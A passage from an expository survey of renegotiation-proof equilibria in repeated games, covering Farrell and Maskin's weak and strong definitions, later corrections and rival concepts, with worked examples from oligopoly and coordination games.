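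The first inequality in each line means an offender who resists the punishment still gets less than in normal play. The second means the punisher gets at least as much as in normal play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a¹ is the penance, in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 finks. Player 1's cheating payoff is 0, which is less than any v₁ in V*. Player 2 gets 3, and no payoff pair in V* gives player 2 more than 8/3. The same penance therefore works for every payoff pair in V*, and the folk theorem holds in full.

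The proof constructs an equilibrium in three parts:

1. In the *normal phase*, the players choose actions that give them v on average.
2. If player i cheats, they play aⁱ for a fixed number of periods, t. If i cheats again during this time, the t periods start again. If j fails to carry out the punishment, i is off the hook and j's own punishment begins.
3. After t periods they return to the normal phase.

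At the start of the punishment, player i's average payoff from then on is

pᵢ = (1 − δᵗ)gᵢ(aⁱ) + δᵗvᵢ.

Let Mᵢ be the highest payoff i can get in the stage game. The punishment is long enough if Mᵢ + t·gᵢ(aⁱ) is less than (t + 1)vᵢ. That is, i gets less in total from one period of the best possible cheating and t periods of punishment than from t + 1 periods of normal play. Some t always satisfies this, because gᵢ(aⁱ) is no higher than the cheating payoff, which is lower than vᵢ. A patient player then has no reason to cheat.

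The offender accepts the punishment because it leads back to the normal phase. With t fixed, pᵢ approaches vᵢ as δ approaches 1, so it exceeds the cheating payoff cᵢ(aⁱ) once δ is close enough to 1. If i resisted, i would get only cᵢ(aⁱ) for one period and then face the same punishment from the beginning. The punisher gets at least as much during the punishment as in the normal phase, and would lose by stopping it.

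Finally, no part of the equilibrium may strictly dominate another. While player 1 is being punished, player 1 expects less than v₁ and player 2 expects at least v₂. The roles are reversed while player 2 is being punished. So the two players never both want to move from one phase to another.

Conversely, every WRP equilibrium must contain punishments of this kind. Take the continuation equilibrium that is worst for player 1 and, if there are several, the one among them that is best for player 2. Let a¹ be its first pair of actions. Player 1 cannot profit from cheating on a¹, even though nothing worse can follow, so the cheating payoff must be no more than v₁. Player 2, the punisher, must expect at least v₂ from the punishment as a whole, or both players could gain by dropping it. Player 2 must also get at least the punishment's average payoff in the first period. If a¹ gave player 2 less,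 the remainder would give player 2 more than that average. The remainder could not also be better for player 1, because it would then dominate the punishment it belongs to. It would therefore be just as bad for player 1 and better for player 2, which contradicts how the punishment was chosen.

### A gap in the proof

The construction is straightforward if some action pair gives exactly v, since the players can repeat it throughout the normal phase. Ray assumes this in his version of the proof. If no action pair gives exactly v, the players have to vary their actions over time to reach it, so their expected future payoffs change slightly from one period to the next. Those changes must never leave both players worse off than in another phase.

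To prevent this, Farrell and Maskin drew a line from the payoffs of a¹ through v and tried to keep all the normal-phase payoffs on it. The line slopes downwards, so whatever one player gains along it the other loses. They needed an action pair with payoffs on the far side of v, and they thought that the players could always produce one by randomizing. But players who randomize independently cannot reach every feasible pair of payoffs. In 2017 Günther, in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gave a counterexample to this step:

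| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose v is (2.5, 1). To get this average in a single period, the players would have to reach (2, 2) half the time, (4, 0) three eighths of the time, and a cell where both get nothing only one eighth of the time. They could do that with a coordinated lottery, but if they randomized independently, they would reach the cells where both get nothing too often. Günther found punishment pairs that satisfy the theorem's conditions for this v but for which the line contains no achievable payoffs on the far side, and the same is true of the line drawn from the payoffs of a². Other punishment pairs do work for this v, so the example shows that a step of the proof fails but doesn't show that (2.5, 1) is not WRP.

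Günther looked for two new action pairs whose payoffs lie on either side of v, on a downward-sloping line, and varied the normal phase between them. This requires a different punishment, because both players might at some point prefer the new normal phase to the original punishment. Player 1's punishment now begins with one period of a¹. From then on, the players follow another sequence of the two new pairs instead of returning to the normal phase. On average, this sequence gives player 1 slightly less than v₁ and player 2 slightly more than v₂.

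The working paper argued that Farrell and Maskin's conditions were sufficient. The published version, by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), contains a proof with "slightly more demanding" conditions. Kivinen and Kuzmics explain that at least one of the two weak inequalities, g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂ and g₁(a²) ≥ v₁, must now be strict, so at least one player must do strictly better when punishing the other than in normal play. The original condition is still enough when a single action pair gives v, as is always the case in the repeated advice games that Kivinen and Kuzmics study. The converse part of the theorem did not need correcting.

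The correction does not affect the market examples that follow, where the punisher can be made strictly better off.

### What renegotiation costs in other games

A weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) punishment must keep the offender's payoff low without reducing the punisher's. The penance in the prisoner's dilemma does both, but in most markets a firm that cuts its rival's profits also cuts its own.

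In a *Cournot duopoly*, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Farrell and Maskin assume that production costs nothing and that the price is 2 minus total output. Together the firms can earn at most 1, by producing 1 unit in total. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 2/3 and earns 4/9. Without renegotiation, patient firms could divide the collusive profit of 1 in any way that gave each a positive share.

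The best way to punish firm 1 is to have it produce nothing while firm 2 produces some large amount x. Firm 2 then earns x(2 − x). If firm 1 deviates, it can earn at most (2 − x)²/4, by producing (2 − x)/2. Raising x makes deviating less attractive, but above 1 it also reduces firm 2's profit. To hold firm 1 to its minimax payoff of 0, firm 2 would have to produce 2 units and sell them at a price of zero.

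Suppose the firms divide the collusive profit so that firm 1 gets v₁ and firm 2 gets 1 − v₁. The punishment must satisfy

(2 − x)²/4 < v₁ and x(2 − x) ≥ 1 − v₁.

v₁ is lowest when both conditions hold with equality, at x = 4/3. Firm 2 then earns 8/9, and firm 1 could earn 1/9 by resisting. So a collusive division is WRP for patient firms only if each gets more than 1/9 of the profit. An even split easily qualifies, and renegotiation rules out only very lopsided divisions.

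Farrell and Maskin's advertising game has a different limitation. Besides the high and low levels described earlier, a firm can choose "dirty" advertising, which works like low advertising unless the rival chooses high, when the dirty advertiser gets 2 and the rival gets −2. The highest total payoff is 3, when one firm advertises high and the other low. To punish firm 1, firm 1 advertises high while firm 2 chooses dirty advertising. Firm 1 could get at most 0 by resisting, which is its minimax payoff, so no punishment could be harsher. But firm 2 gets only 2 while punishing, so it would lose by doing so if it normally received more. The same applies to firm 1 when it punishes firm 2, so neither can normally receive more than 2, and when they share the full 3, neither can receive less than 1.

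### Undercutting and random prices

Renegotiation is a much greater problem in a *Bertrand duopoly*, where firms set prices and all the customers go to the cheaper one. With the same demand and no costs, the best total profit is again 1, at a price of 1. Suppose first that the firms do not randomize. Whatever firm 2 earns while punishing firm 1, firm 1 could earn almost as much by charging a tiny bit less. Firm 1's cheating payoff is therefore at least as high as the punisher's profit, and the conditions of Theorem 1 give

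v₁ ≥ c₁(a¹) ≥ g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂.

The same argument with the firms exchanged shows that v₂ is at least v₁, so the two firms must earn equal amounts, both in the equilibrium and in each of its continuations. If one continuation gave them more than another, both firms would be better off in it, so all continuations must give the same amount. Nothing a firm does can then affect its future profits, so the firms price at cost, as they would in a one-shot game.

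Farrell and Maskin escape this conclusion by letting the punisher choose its price at random. Firm 1, the offender, stays out of the market by charging more than 1. Firm 2, the punisher, sets the probabilities so that firm 1 would expect the same profit, π, from any price in the range firm 2 uses. A higher price would earn firm 1 more per sale but be less likely to undercut firm 2. Firm 2 charges 1 with probability π and otherwise something lower, and it earns π(1 − log π) on average, where log is the natural logarithm. This is more than π, so the punisher can earn more than the offender could get by resisting.

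When the firms divide the whole collusive profit, the condition becomes vᵢ(2 − log vᵢ) > 1 for each firm, or vᵢ greater than about 0.318. Each firm must therefore get almost a third of the profit, compared with a ninth in the Cournot market. At the 0.318 limit, firm 2 would charge 1 about a third of the time and otherwise a price between roughly 0.17 and 1, earning about 0.682.

The result for firms that don't randomize depends heavily on their being able to undercut by an arbitrarily small amount. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, found that if prices come in discrete steps, the WRP requirement does not eliminate any relevant subgame-perfect outcome. Suppose prices come in pennies and the firms normally share the market equally. The punisher can charge the lowest price at which serving the whole market earns at least its normal profit.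 To undercut that price, the offender would have to go a full penny lower, where the whole market is worth less than its own normal profit. This satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 without randomizing. Since real prices do come in pennies, the bleak version of the result reflects the model's assumption about undercutting more than a real limit on cartels.

In one game, which Farrell and Maskin took from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, randomizing doesn't help either. The game is stone-scissors-paper, except that a tie is as bad as a loss.

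| | Stone | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the one-shot equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and win a third of the time. They could do better by taking turns to win, which would give them about 1/2 each if they were patient. But no WRP equilibrium gives them more than 1/3.

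Suppose player 2 is punishing player 1 and chooses stone with probability p, scissors with probability q and paper with probability r. Player 1 can choose the action that beats player 2's most likely one, and so win with a probability equal to the largest of p, q and r. Player 2 cannot win more often than that, because only one of player 2's actions beats whichever action player 1 chooses. The offender's cheating payoff is again at least as high as the punisher's payoff. The argument from the Bertrand market therefore applies, and the players play the one-shot equilibrium in every period, however patient they are.

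### Efficient equilibria in almost every game

Shapley's game is a rare exception in having no efficient WRP equilibrium. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that a *generic* two-player game with finitely many actions has a Pareto-efficient WRP equilibrium if the players are patient enough. An equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if no feasible payoffs would be better for both players. "Generic" means that the result holds for an open and dense set of games, where each game is written as a list of its payoffs. A small enough change to the payoffs of a game in this set keeps it in the set, and an arbitrarily small change can bring any exceptional game into it. Shapley's game is exceptional because of its exact symmetry and ties, and slightly different payoffs would restore an efficient WRP equilibrium.

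The proof moves a target along the efficient payoffs, from player 2's favourite point to player 1's. For each target, Evans and Maskin rescale the game so that the target gives both players 0 and no outcome has a positive total. They then raise payoffs to make every total exactly 0. In the resulting zero-sum game, each player can guarantee a certain amount, the *value* of the game to that player. The value to player 1 is at least 0 when the target is player 2's favourite point, and the value to player 2 is at least 0 when it is player 1's. For some target in between, the value can be 0 to both. At that target, each player has a strategy that holds the other to 0, and can use it without getting less than 0. Those are the two requirements for a punishment in Theorem 1, apart from the strict inequality, and the rest of the proof shows that the strict inequality fails only in exceptional games.

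The theorem guarantees that at least one efficient agreement survives, but it does not guarantee that the players can divide the gains as they like, or specify how patient they have to be. It also concerns only the payoffs that the players expect at the start, so their punishments can still be wasteful. In the Cournot market, a firm that punishes its rival by producing 4/3 earns 8/9 while the rival earns nothing, although together they could earn 1. During the punishment, both firms would gain from some other division of the full profit. Under the WRP definition, such a division matters only if it is already part of their equilibrium.

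## 1987–1996: the dispute over a stronger definition

Defecting in every period of the prisoner's dilemma is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP). But players who can discuss skipping a punishment can presumably also discuss switching to cooperation backed by penance. A sufficient test therefore has to compare an agreement with alternatives outside it. The dispute was over which outside agreements should count as real alternatives.

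### Strong renegotiation-proofness

The most demanding answer is to count every feasible outcome. Ariel Rubinstein had defined a concept of this kind in 1980. With two players, an equilibrium is *strongly perfect* if all its continuation equilibria, including the punishments, are Pareto-efficient. Farrell and Maskin thought this unduly restrictive. If an alternative would itself fall apart through renegotiation, they argued, its existence is no objection to anything. So they counted only WRP alternatives:

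A WRP equilibrium σ is *strongly renegotiation-proof* (SRP) if no WRP equilibrium of the same repeated game strictly Pareto-dominates any continuation equilibrium of σ.

When players are patient, the hard part is finding punishments that hurt the offender without leaving both players preferring some other WRP equilibrium. There are two ways to do this.

An equilibrium can be strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if the players never reach a point where both could do better. In the prisoner's dilemma, penance gives the cheat −1 and the injured player 3. Three times the injured player's payoff plus the cheat's is 8 under both penance and mutual cooperation, and no feasible outcome gives a higher total. Any mixture of the two also gives 8, so there is never an alternative that both players would prefer. Cooperation backed by penance is therefore SRP, while finking in every period is not.

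In the Cournot market, a punishment wastes no profit only if the two firms produce 1 unit in total. In the harshest such punishment, the offender produces nothing while the punisher produces 1 unit and takes the whole profit. But the offender could earn 1/4 by producing half a unit instead. A collusive division is therefore SRP only if each firm gets more than 1/4 of the profit, whereas WRP required only 1/9.

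An 80–20 split shows why the range shrinks. To keep the smaller firm from earning 0.2 or more by resisting, the larger firm must produce more than about 1.1 units, which pushes total profit below 1. During such a punishment, both firms would prefer another division of the full profit that gives each more than 1/9. That division is WRP, so the 80–20 agreement fails.

The other way is to give the punisher a payoff so high that no WRP equilibrium could give it more. In the advertising game, if firm 1 cheats, it advertises high for some periods while firm 2 chooses dirty advertising, so firm 1 gets −2 and firm 2 gets 2. They then take turns advertising high so that firm 1 averages 1 and firm 2 averages 2. The dirty phase is wasteful, because the firms' payoffs total 0 when they could total 3. But firm 2 gets 2 throughout, and no WRP equilibrium gives it more, so there is none that both firms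 would prefer. The agreement is therefore SRP, even though the game has no strongly perfect equilibrium.

In the Bertrand market neither way works. If the punisher charges 1 and takes the whole profit, the offender can take nearly all of it by charging slightly less, so an efficient punishment doesn't deter. No WRP equilibrium can give the punisher more than about 0.682. The punisher can earn that much by randomizing its price, but the offender could then earn about 0.318 by resisting. Accepting the punishment and then returning to the worst efficient WRP division would give the offender less on average, since that division also pays it only 0.318. Farrell and Maskin report that no SRP equilibrium exists for patient firms.

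| Game, with patient players | Efficient payoffs that are WRP | Efficient payoffs that are SRP |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | All that give both players more than the minimax | The same |
| Cournot duopoly | Each firm gets more than 1/9 of the profit | Each gets more than 1/4 |
| Advertising game | Each firm gets between 1 and 2, out of 3 | The same |
| Bertrand duopoly | Each firm gets more than about 0.318 of the profit | None |

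### Agreements that veto each other

It would be odd to conclude from the Bertrand result that firms that talk can agree on nothing. Every efficient agreement is ruled out because it depends on punishments that both firms would abandon for another WRP agreement. But that other agreement has the same weakness, so the firms would have no more reason to trust it.

Farrell and Maskin introduced strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium because they didn't find every weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium credible, but they admitted that their definition lets any WRP equilibrium, credible or not, eliminate others. They concluded that an SRP equilibrium is credible but that some credible equilibria may not be SRP.

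Their intermediate concept, *relatively strong renegotiation-proofness* (RSRP), limits which equilibria can be used to rule out others. An equilibrium is RSRP if its continuation payoffs all lie on the Pareto frontier of the payoffs in some collection of WRP equilibria, and no larger collection containing that one has such an equilibrium. If SRP equilibria exist, the largest collection is the set of all WRP equilibria, so RSRP and SRP coincide. If none exists, as in the Bertrand market, some WRP equilibria are excluded from the collection and cannot rule out others. An RSRP equilibrium exists for every discount factor. But the definition excludes these equilibria only because no equilibrium would qualify if they were included, which is a weak reason for players to disregard them.

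Another possibility is that SRP equilibria fail to exist only because the models leave out something that real parties can do. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) let the players pay each other. In each period both players receive an amount of a transferable good worth more than three times the largest gain or loss in the stage game. Baliga and Evans proved that an SRP equilibrium then exists for almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, if the players are patient. As δ approaches 1, the SRP payoffs approach the full set of efficient payoffs above the minimax.

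A fine is a good punishment because the injured player receives whatever the offender pays. But unless the efficient actions are already a Nash equilibrium, some punishments must also involve inefficient actions. If the players kept choosing the efficient actions during punishments and merely raised the fine, an offender could refuse to pay and choose their best reply instead. The payoffs the two players could secure this way add up to more than the total available, so no system of fines can hold both of them below those payoffs. Baliga and Evans also note that an offender facing a very lopsided punishment might refuse to pay out of resentment, even if refusing left them worse off. The theory excludes this possibility by assumption.

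### Chains of domination

Bernheim and Ray kept the requirement that WRP imposes but changed how sets of equilibria are compared. A set of equilibria is *internally consistent* if it contains all its members' continuations and no member strictly Pareto-dominates another. An internally consistent set A *directly dominates* another, B, if some equilibrium in A strictly Pareto-dominates some equilibrium in B. A *dominates* B if a finite chain of direct dominations leads from A to B. An internally consistent set is *consistent* if it dominates every set that dominates it.

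Suppose there are three sets, P, Q and R, where Q directly dominates P, R directly dominates Q, and P directly dominates R. None of them is SRP, because each has a rival that is better for both players at some point. All three are consistent, because each dominates both of the others, directly or through a chain. The idea is that players tempted to leave P for Q will realise that they might later leave Q for R, and then R for P, so they have no reason to regard Q as more secure.

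Bernheim and Ray proved that a consistent set always exists. They also worked out the consistent equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma for a range of payoffs and found that, for some intermediate discount factors, the players must cycle between different actions. But as Farrell and Maskin observe, the reasoning that is supposed to keep players in P may not convince them, especially if Q is itself consistent. When they are due to carry out a punishment in P, both would still gain by switching to Q, and a possible return to P later doesn't cancel that gain.

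Debraj Ray also came to doubt internal consistency itself. In an example from his lecture notes, the players expect to use only two continuations, which pay (1, 2) and (2, 1). Neither dominates the other, so the set passes the WRP test. But players who expect to choose between these continuations from tomorrow onwards can also switch between them over time, and use the resulting payoffs to reward and punish what they do today. That could support an outcome today worth 8 to each of them, which would make parts of the original set unattractive to both. So a set can pass the test even though believing in it would let the players do better.

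### Punishments that both players dislike

David Pearce rejected the WRP requirement altogether. Xue takes from Geir Asheim a game that illustrates the disagreement, in which two players repeat the same game forever with δ = 1/2.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | −5, 4 |
| B | −5, −5 | 1, 2 | −5, −5 | −5, 3 |
| C | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 2, 1 | −5, 2 |
| D | 4, −5 | 2, −5 | 3, −5 | 0, 0 |

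The players would like to choose A in every period, but either could gain 1 by switching to D. Suppose they agree that they will both choose B once if player 1 cheats, or both choose C once if player 2 cheats, and then return to A. If player 1 cheats, player 1 gets 1 instead of 3 in the punishment period. That loss of 2 one period later is equivalent to a loss of 1 now, which is just enough to deter cheating. The same holds for player 2.

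But both players dislike the punishment. When player 1's punishment begins, player 1 can expect an average of 2 and player 2 an average of 2.5, whereas both would get 3 by returning to A immediately. As Xue explains, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that sustains A has punishments that are worse for both players than A. The only WRP equilibrium is to choose D forever, which gives both players 0, the least either can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. SRP and consistency build on WRP, so they give the same result.

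Suppose that player 1 has cheated and proposes that they skip the punishment at B and return to A. Cooperation at A depends on that punishment. If the players always skipped it, they would gain by cheating and could not expect to keep choosing A. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, therefore regards the proposal as not credible. In this theory, players will not renegotiate to an equilibrium σ if σ could itself lead to a point where all of them would rather restart σ. Cooperation at A could lead to such a point, so the players will not renegotiate to it. The punishment therefore stands, and they can earn 3 each.

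Farrell and Maskin describe Pearce's theory as comparing sets of equilibria by their worst members. An equilibrium may contain some continuations that are worse for everyone than others, provided that no other set has a worst member that beats one of them. Pearce found that under this definition the welfare loss from renegotiation disappears as the players become very patient. The drawback is that players carry out a punishment even when both know that their own agreement contains something better for both. Skipping the punishment once would benefit both if it had no effect on later behaviour, but they have to carry it out because of what skipping it would imply about the future.

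Asheim looked for a set of equilibria in which no member could overturn another, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium outside the set could be overturned by some member. In the game above, no such set exists if it has to be the same after every history. The only candidate is choosing D for ever, which gives a payoff of 0 and so cannot overturn an equilibrium with a payoff of 3. Xue reports that if the set may depend on history, there are several solutions, which between them allow the players to repeat any of A, B, C and D.

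Xue attributed the paradox to the assumption that players always renegotiate after a breach. In this game, expecting a return to A encourages players to cheat. He proposed that a player who considers deviating should not count on the other to renegotiate, and should fear the worst subgame-perfect punishment. For two players, this leaves every subgame-perfect agreement that no other subgame-perfect agreement improves on, so A is secure. The proposal removes the paradox but has a serious drawback, since it amounts to assuming that players negotiate well at the start and cannot rely on doing so again. The theory of renegotiation was developed to remove this asymmetry.

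### Equal bargaining power

The definitions so far allow an objection to a punishment only if both players would gain by dropping it. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, also allow an objection from one player, as a theory of bargaining might. They study games in which the players have identical positions. A player can object to a continuation that gives them a payoff x if another self-enforcing agreement never gives any player a payoff as low as x, whatever has happened. An equilibrium that is open to no such objection is a *consistent bargaining equilibrium*.

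Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti limited their theory to symmetric games because, they said in their 1989 working paper, there was no satisfying theory of what gives players bargaining power. In a symmetric game, they said, bargaining power is presumably equal, whatever its source. Their theory therefore offers little help when one firm has lower costs or more customers than its rival.

For the prisoner's dilemma it gives a very different answer from WRP. In a *one-round war*, both players defect once after any cheating and then return to cooperation. The cheat gains 1 and loses 2 in the next period, so the war deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2. Nobody wants to cooperate alone during the war, so the agreement is subgame-perfect. The lowest average payoff either player can expect from it is 2δ, at the start of a war.

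For every δ below 1, a cheat who faces penance expects 3δ − 1, which is less than the 2δ that the war would give each player. With δ = 0.9, the cheat expects 1.7 from penance and 1.8 from the war. The cheat can therefore object that there is a workable agreement under which nobody ever does this badly. The injured player expects 2.1 from the penance and would want to keep it, but under this theory the objection succeeds.

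Abreu and colleagues showed that, under modest assumptions, players who observe each other's actions always behave the same way as each other in a consistent bargaining equilibrium, even after one of them has cheated. Their expected payoffs are therefore always equal, so a punishment that hurts the offender must hurt the other player equally, and weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) rules out exactly such punishments.

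### Norms that outlast renegotiation

Farrell and Maskin assumed that an old agreement has no force once the players replace it. In 1988, Peter DeMarzo assumed instead that a social norm supports the original agreement and that any player can insist on returning to it at any time. A renegotiation therefore succeeds only if everyone involved will prefer the new agreement now and at every later point. Asheim also used such norms, and Farrell and Maskin summarize his explanation of how a norm can deter players from renegotiating even when they are free to do so.

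In the one-round war, for example, suppose player 1 has cheated. The norm calls for both players to fink once and then cooperate, but they agree to skip the war and cooperate immediately. Player 2 can now do better by finking while player 1 cooperates, collecting 3, and then appealing to the norm. Player 2 escapes punishment because the norm required player 2 to fink in that period and requires cooperation in the next. Player 1 anticipates this and won't cooperate either.

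No other new agreement solves the problem. Under the norm, each player gets 2 after the war, so a new agreement that neither would later abandon has to give each of them at least 2 from the next period on. Giving each exactly 2, whatever they do during the war, is the only feasible way to do that. Nothing then discourages finking during the war, so both fink, as they would under the norm.

Grim punishment lacks this protection. After any breach, the norm gives both players 0 forever, so neither would want to appeal to it. They can replace it with cooperation backed by penance, which gives both more than 0 after every history when δ is above 1/3.

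The table compares four agreements in the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. It shows which ones each theory allows.

| Agreement | Cheat and injured player expect after a breach | WRP | SRP | Pearce | DeMarzo's norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fink | 0, 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cooperate, with grim punishment | 0, 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Cooperate, with a one-round war | 1.8, 1.8 | No | No | No | Yes |
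| Cooperate, with penance | 1.7, 2.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pearce's theory excludes the one-round war here because the players have a credible alternative, which is cooperation backed by penance. They never both want to restart that agreement, since the injured player does better during the penance. Asheim's four-action game had no such alternative. Players with equal bargaining power would overturn the penance, even though it is the only agreement that all four theories in the table allow.

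DeMarzo found that, in a class of two-player games, patient players can reach any payoffs above the minimax, as in the folk theorem. In every game they can reach any efficient payoffs above it, so renegotiation hardly restricts them. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the norm would still bind the players after both had agreed to ignore it. This is more plausible for a custom shared by a whole community than for a private deal between two firms.

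Bergin and MacLeod (1993), in *Efficiency and Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied the existing definitions together. They treated an agreement as a rule that assigns a set of payoffs to each history, and showed how different axioms about such rules lead to the different concepts. They also proposed their own concept, *recursive efficiency*. Their framework shows which assumptions separate the theories, but the choice between those assumptions still depends on what one believes about negotiation. Later economists tried to avoid relying on such beliefs by modelling the offers and replies explicitly.

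### Games with a known last period

Much of the dispute disappears if the players know when the game will end, because they can work backward from the last period to determine what is credible. Ray's notes give a definition for two players that works like perfect coalition-proofness. An equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if what it prescribes after every first-period result is itself renegotiation-proof, and if no other equilibrium that meets this condition is strictly better for both players. Each equilibrium is compared only with others whose continuations are already known to be renegotiation-proof, so equilibria cannot rule each other out in a circle.

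The results can still be surprising. In one of Ray's examples, a lender makes a new loan to the same borrower in each period and chooses which of two projects the money will finance. The lender doesn't care which, but the borrower earns more on the good project (say 30%) than on the bad one (say 8%). If interest is 10%, defaulting costs the borrower a fixed 110, and there is no discounting, the lender can safely lend 100 in a single period, because the borrower would then owe 110.

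With two periods, the lender can threaten to finance the bad project in the second period if the borrower defaults in the first. That would cost the borrower another 22, so the lender can safely lend 120 in the first period and require a repayment of 132. The threat is renegotiation-proof because the lender gains nothing by dropping it.

Suppose the bad project can use no more than 110. With three periods, the lender can't deter default in the first by threatening to finance the bad project in the second, because the second loan should be 120, which is too much for the bad project. Carrying out the threat would mean a smaller loan and less money for both the lender and borrower, so they would renegotiate. Without the threat, the first loan falls back to 100. A fourth period makes the threat possible again. Over four periods the loans are therefore 120, 100, 120 and 100, so cooperation breaks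 down every other period even though nobody defaults.

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna studied how renegotiation-proof payoffs change as the number of periods grows. According to Farrell and Maskin, the set of average payoffs approaches a connected set, which is either a single point or consists entirely of Pareto-efficient payoffs. The efficient case is generic. The earlier game with equilibria worth 3 each and 1 each gives a single point, since the players get 3 in every period. With a long horizon, then, renegotiation usually either destroys all useful threats or leaves enough to support efficient play.

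### Three or more players

The WRP and SRP definitions can be stated for any number of players, and Farrell and Maskin say that all their results extend naturally. They had doubts about larger groups, however, because both definitions cover only changes that everyone would accept.

Xue gives an example of what a test requiring unanimity overlooks. An agreement pays players 1 and 2 nothing in every period and gives player 3 a payoff of 2, the most that player 3 can get. No one can gain by deviating alone, but players 1 and 2 could coordinate and take turns earning 9, which would leave player 3 with 1. Since player 3 can't do better than 2, no alternative is better for all three. The agreement therefore passes any test that requires unanimity, although it is hard to see why players 1 and 2 would keep to it.

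A theory for larger groups would need to combine the tests in this section with the credible group deviations of coalition-proofness. Perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium does this in games with a last period, and Asheim extended it to games without one. But Xue notes that with two players the extension coincides with his own concept for pairs, which has no solution in the four-action game unless the solution is allowed to depend on history.

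### Talk after cheating in the laboratory

Experiments have mostly tested the simplest prediction, that players who can talk after a breach will call off the punishment and so lose the benefit of the threat. In Cooper and Kühn's cartel experiment, described earlier, the results supported the first part of this prediction more than the second, apparently because subjects could also scold those who cheated.

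*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) reported a result closer to the theory. Subjects played a two-stage game. Some could talk only before the game, while others could also talk between the stages. Talking beforehand significantly increased cooperation only when subjects could not talk again between the stages. This suggests that people sometimes discount a threat because they expect to discuss it again.

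Neither experiment helps to choose between SRP, consistent sets and Pearce's definition, because those concepts were designed for games without a last period. In a two-stage game, backward induction largely determines which equilibria are renegotiation-proof.

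## What the definitions say about a game played once

Farrell and Maskin defined weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) and strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium for infinitely repeated games. A one-shot game is a repeated game that ends after its first period, so one can try applying the definitions to it word for word. The conclusions below about WRP and SRP equilibrium in one-shot games are inferences from those definitions, not published results.

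### When everyone knows the payoffs

Take a Nash equilibrium s of a one-shot game with complete information, meaning that every player knows everyone's payoffs.

1. Once the players have acted, nothing remains to play. So s has only one continuation equilibrium, which is s itself, seen from before anyone has acted.
2. WRP only compares an equilibrium's continuation equilibria with each other. Here there is only one, so every Nash equilibrium is WRP.
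3. SRP adds a comparison with other WRP equilibria. Since every Nash equilibrium is WRP, s is SRP exactly when no other Nash equilibrium is strictly better for everyone.
4. With two players, the coalition-proof equilibria are the same undominated Nash equilibria.

If the two firms in the cartel game played only Period 2, it would be WRP for both to charge Low, both to charge Medium, or both to charge High. Only High, which pays each firm 120, would be SRP and coalition-proof. Farrell and Maskin come closest to this conclusion when they consider players who care so little about the future that they play a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every period. Repeating a one-shot equilibrium that no other dominates is then both WRP and SRP.

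In a one-shot game, agreements cannot rule each other out in a cycle, as they did in the repeated Bertrand market, because a one-shot equilibrium does not rely on punishments. If the game has finitely many actions, some Nash equilibrium has the highest total payoff of all the Nash equilibria. No other Nash equilibrium can be better for every player, so at least one strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium exists.

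With three players, SRP and coalition-proofness can select different equilibria. In the earlier game between A, B and C, (U, L, 1) is SRP because it is better for all three players than any other equilibrium, but coalition-proofness selects (D, R, 2). The right answer depends on whether A and B can talk without C.

It also matters whether the conversation before a game counts as part of the game. Suppose the two firms agree to charge High if they have a polite conversation first and Low if they don't. This agreement has two continuation equilibria, one of which is better for both firms, so it isn't weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP). But an agreement to charge Low whatever anyone says is WRP, because every conversation has the same result.

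### A game with two types

*Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) studies situations like two pedestrians meeting head-on and trying to pass each other. Each has a private reason to prefer one side, but neither wants a collision. Both choose L or R at the same time. A player of type u gets 1 − u if both choose L, u if both choose R, and 0 if their choices differ.

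Heller and Kuzmics let u take any value from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose instead that each player is equally likely to have u = 0.2 or u = 0.8, whatever the other's type. A player with u = 0.2, the *left type*, gets 0.8 from matching on L and 0.2 from matching on R. For the *right type*, with u = 0.8, these payoffs are reversed.

| Agreement | Left type expects | Right type expects | Average |
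|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites: each plays their preferred side | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always L | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Talk, and play L if they disagree | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Talk, and hold a fair lottery if they disagree | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

All four are Bayesian Nash equilibria. Under favourites, the other player prefers the same side half the time, so each type gets 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.4. Playing the less preferred side would average only 0.1.

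In the two agreements with talk, the players say at the same time which side they prefer, and they play that side if they agree. For the lottery, each also says 0 or 1 at random. If they disagree about the side, they play L when the numbers differ and R when they match, so neither player can influence the odds. Each then gets 0.5 on average, which makes the average payoff from the whole agreement (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. A player who lied about their preference would get only 0.35.

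If we apply WRP literally, the agreement with the lottery would fail. Each player expects 0.8 after two left types have spoken, but only 0.5 after a left type and a right type have spoken, so the first continuation looks better for both. This result is strange, because a left type and a right type want to go in different directions and cannot get 0.8 each.

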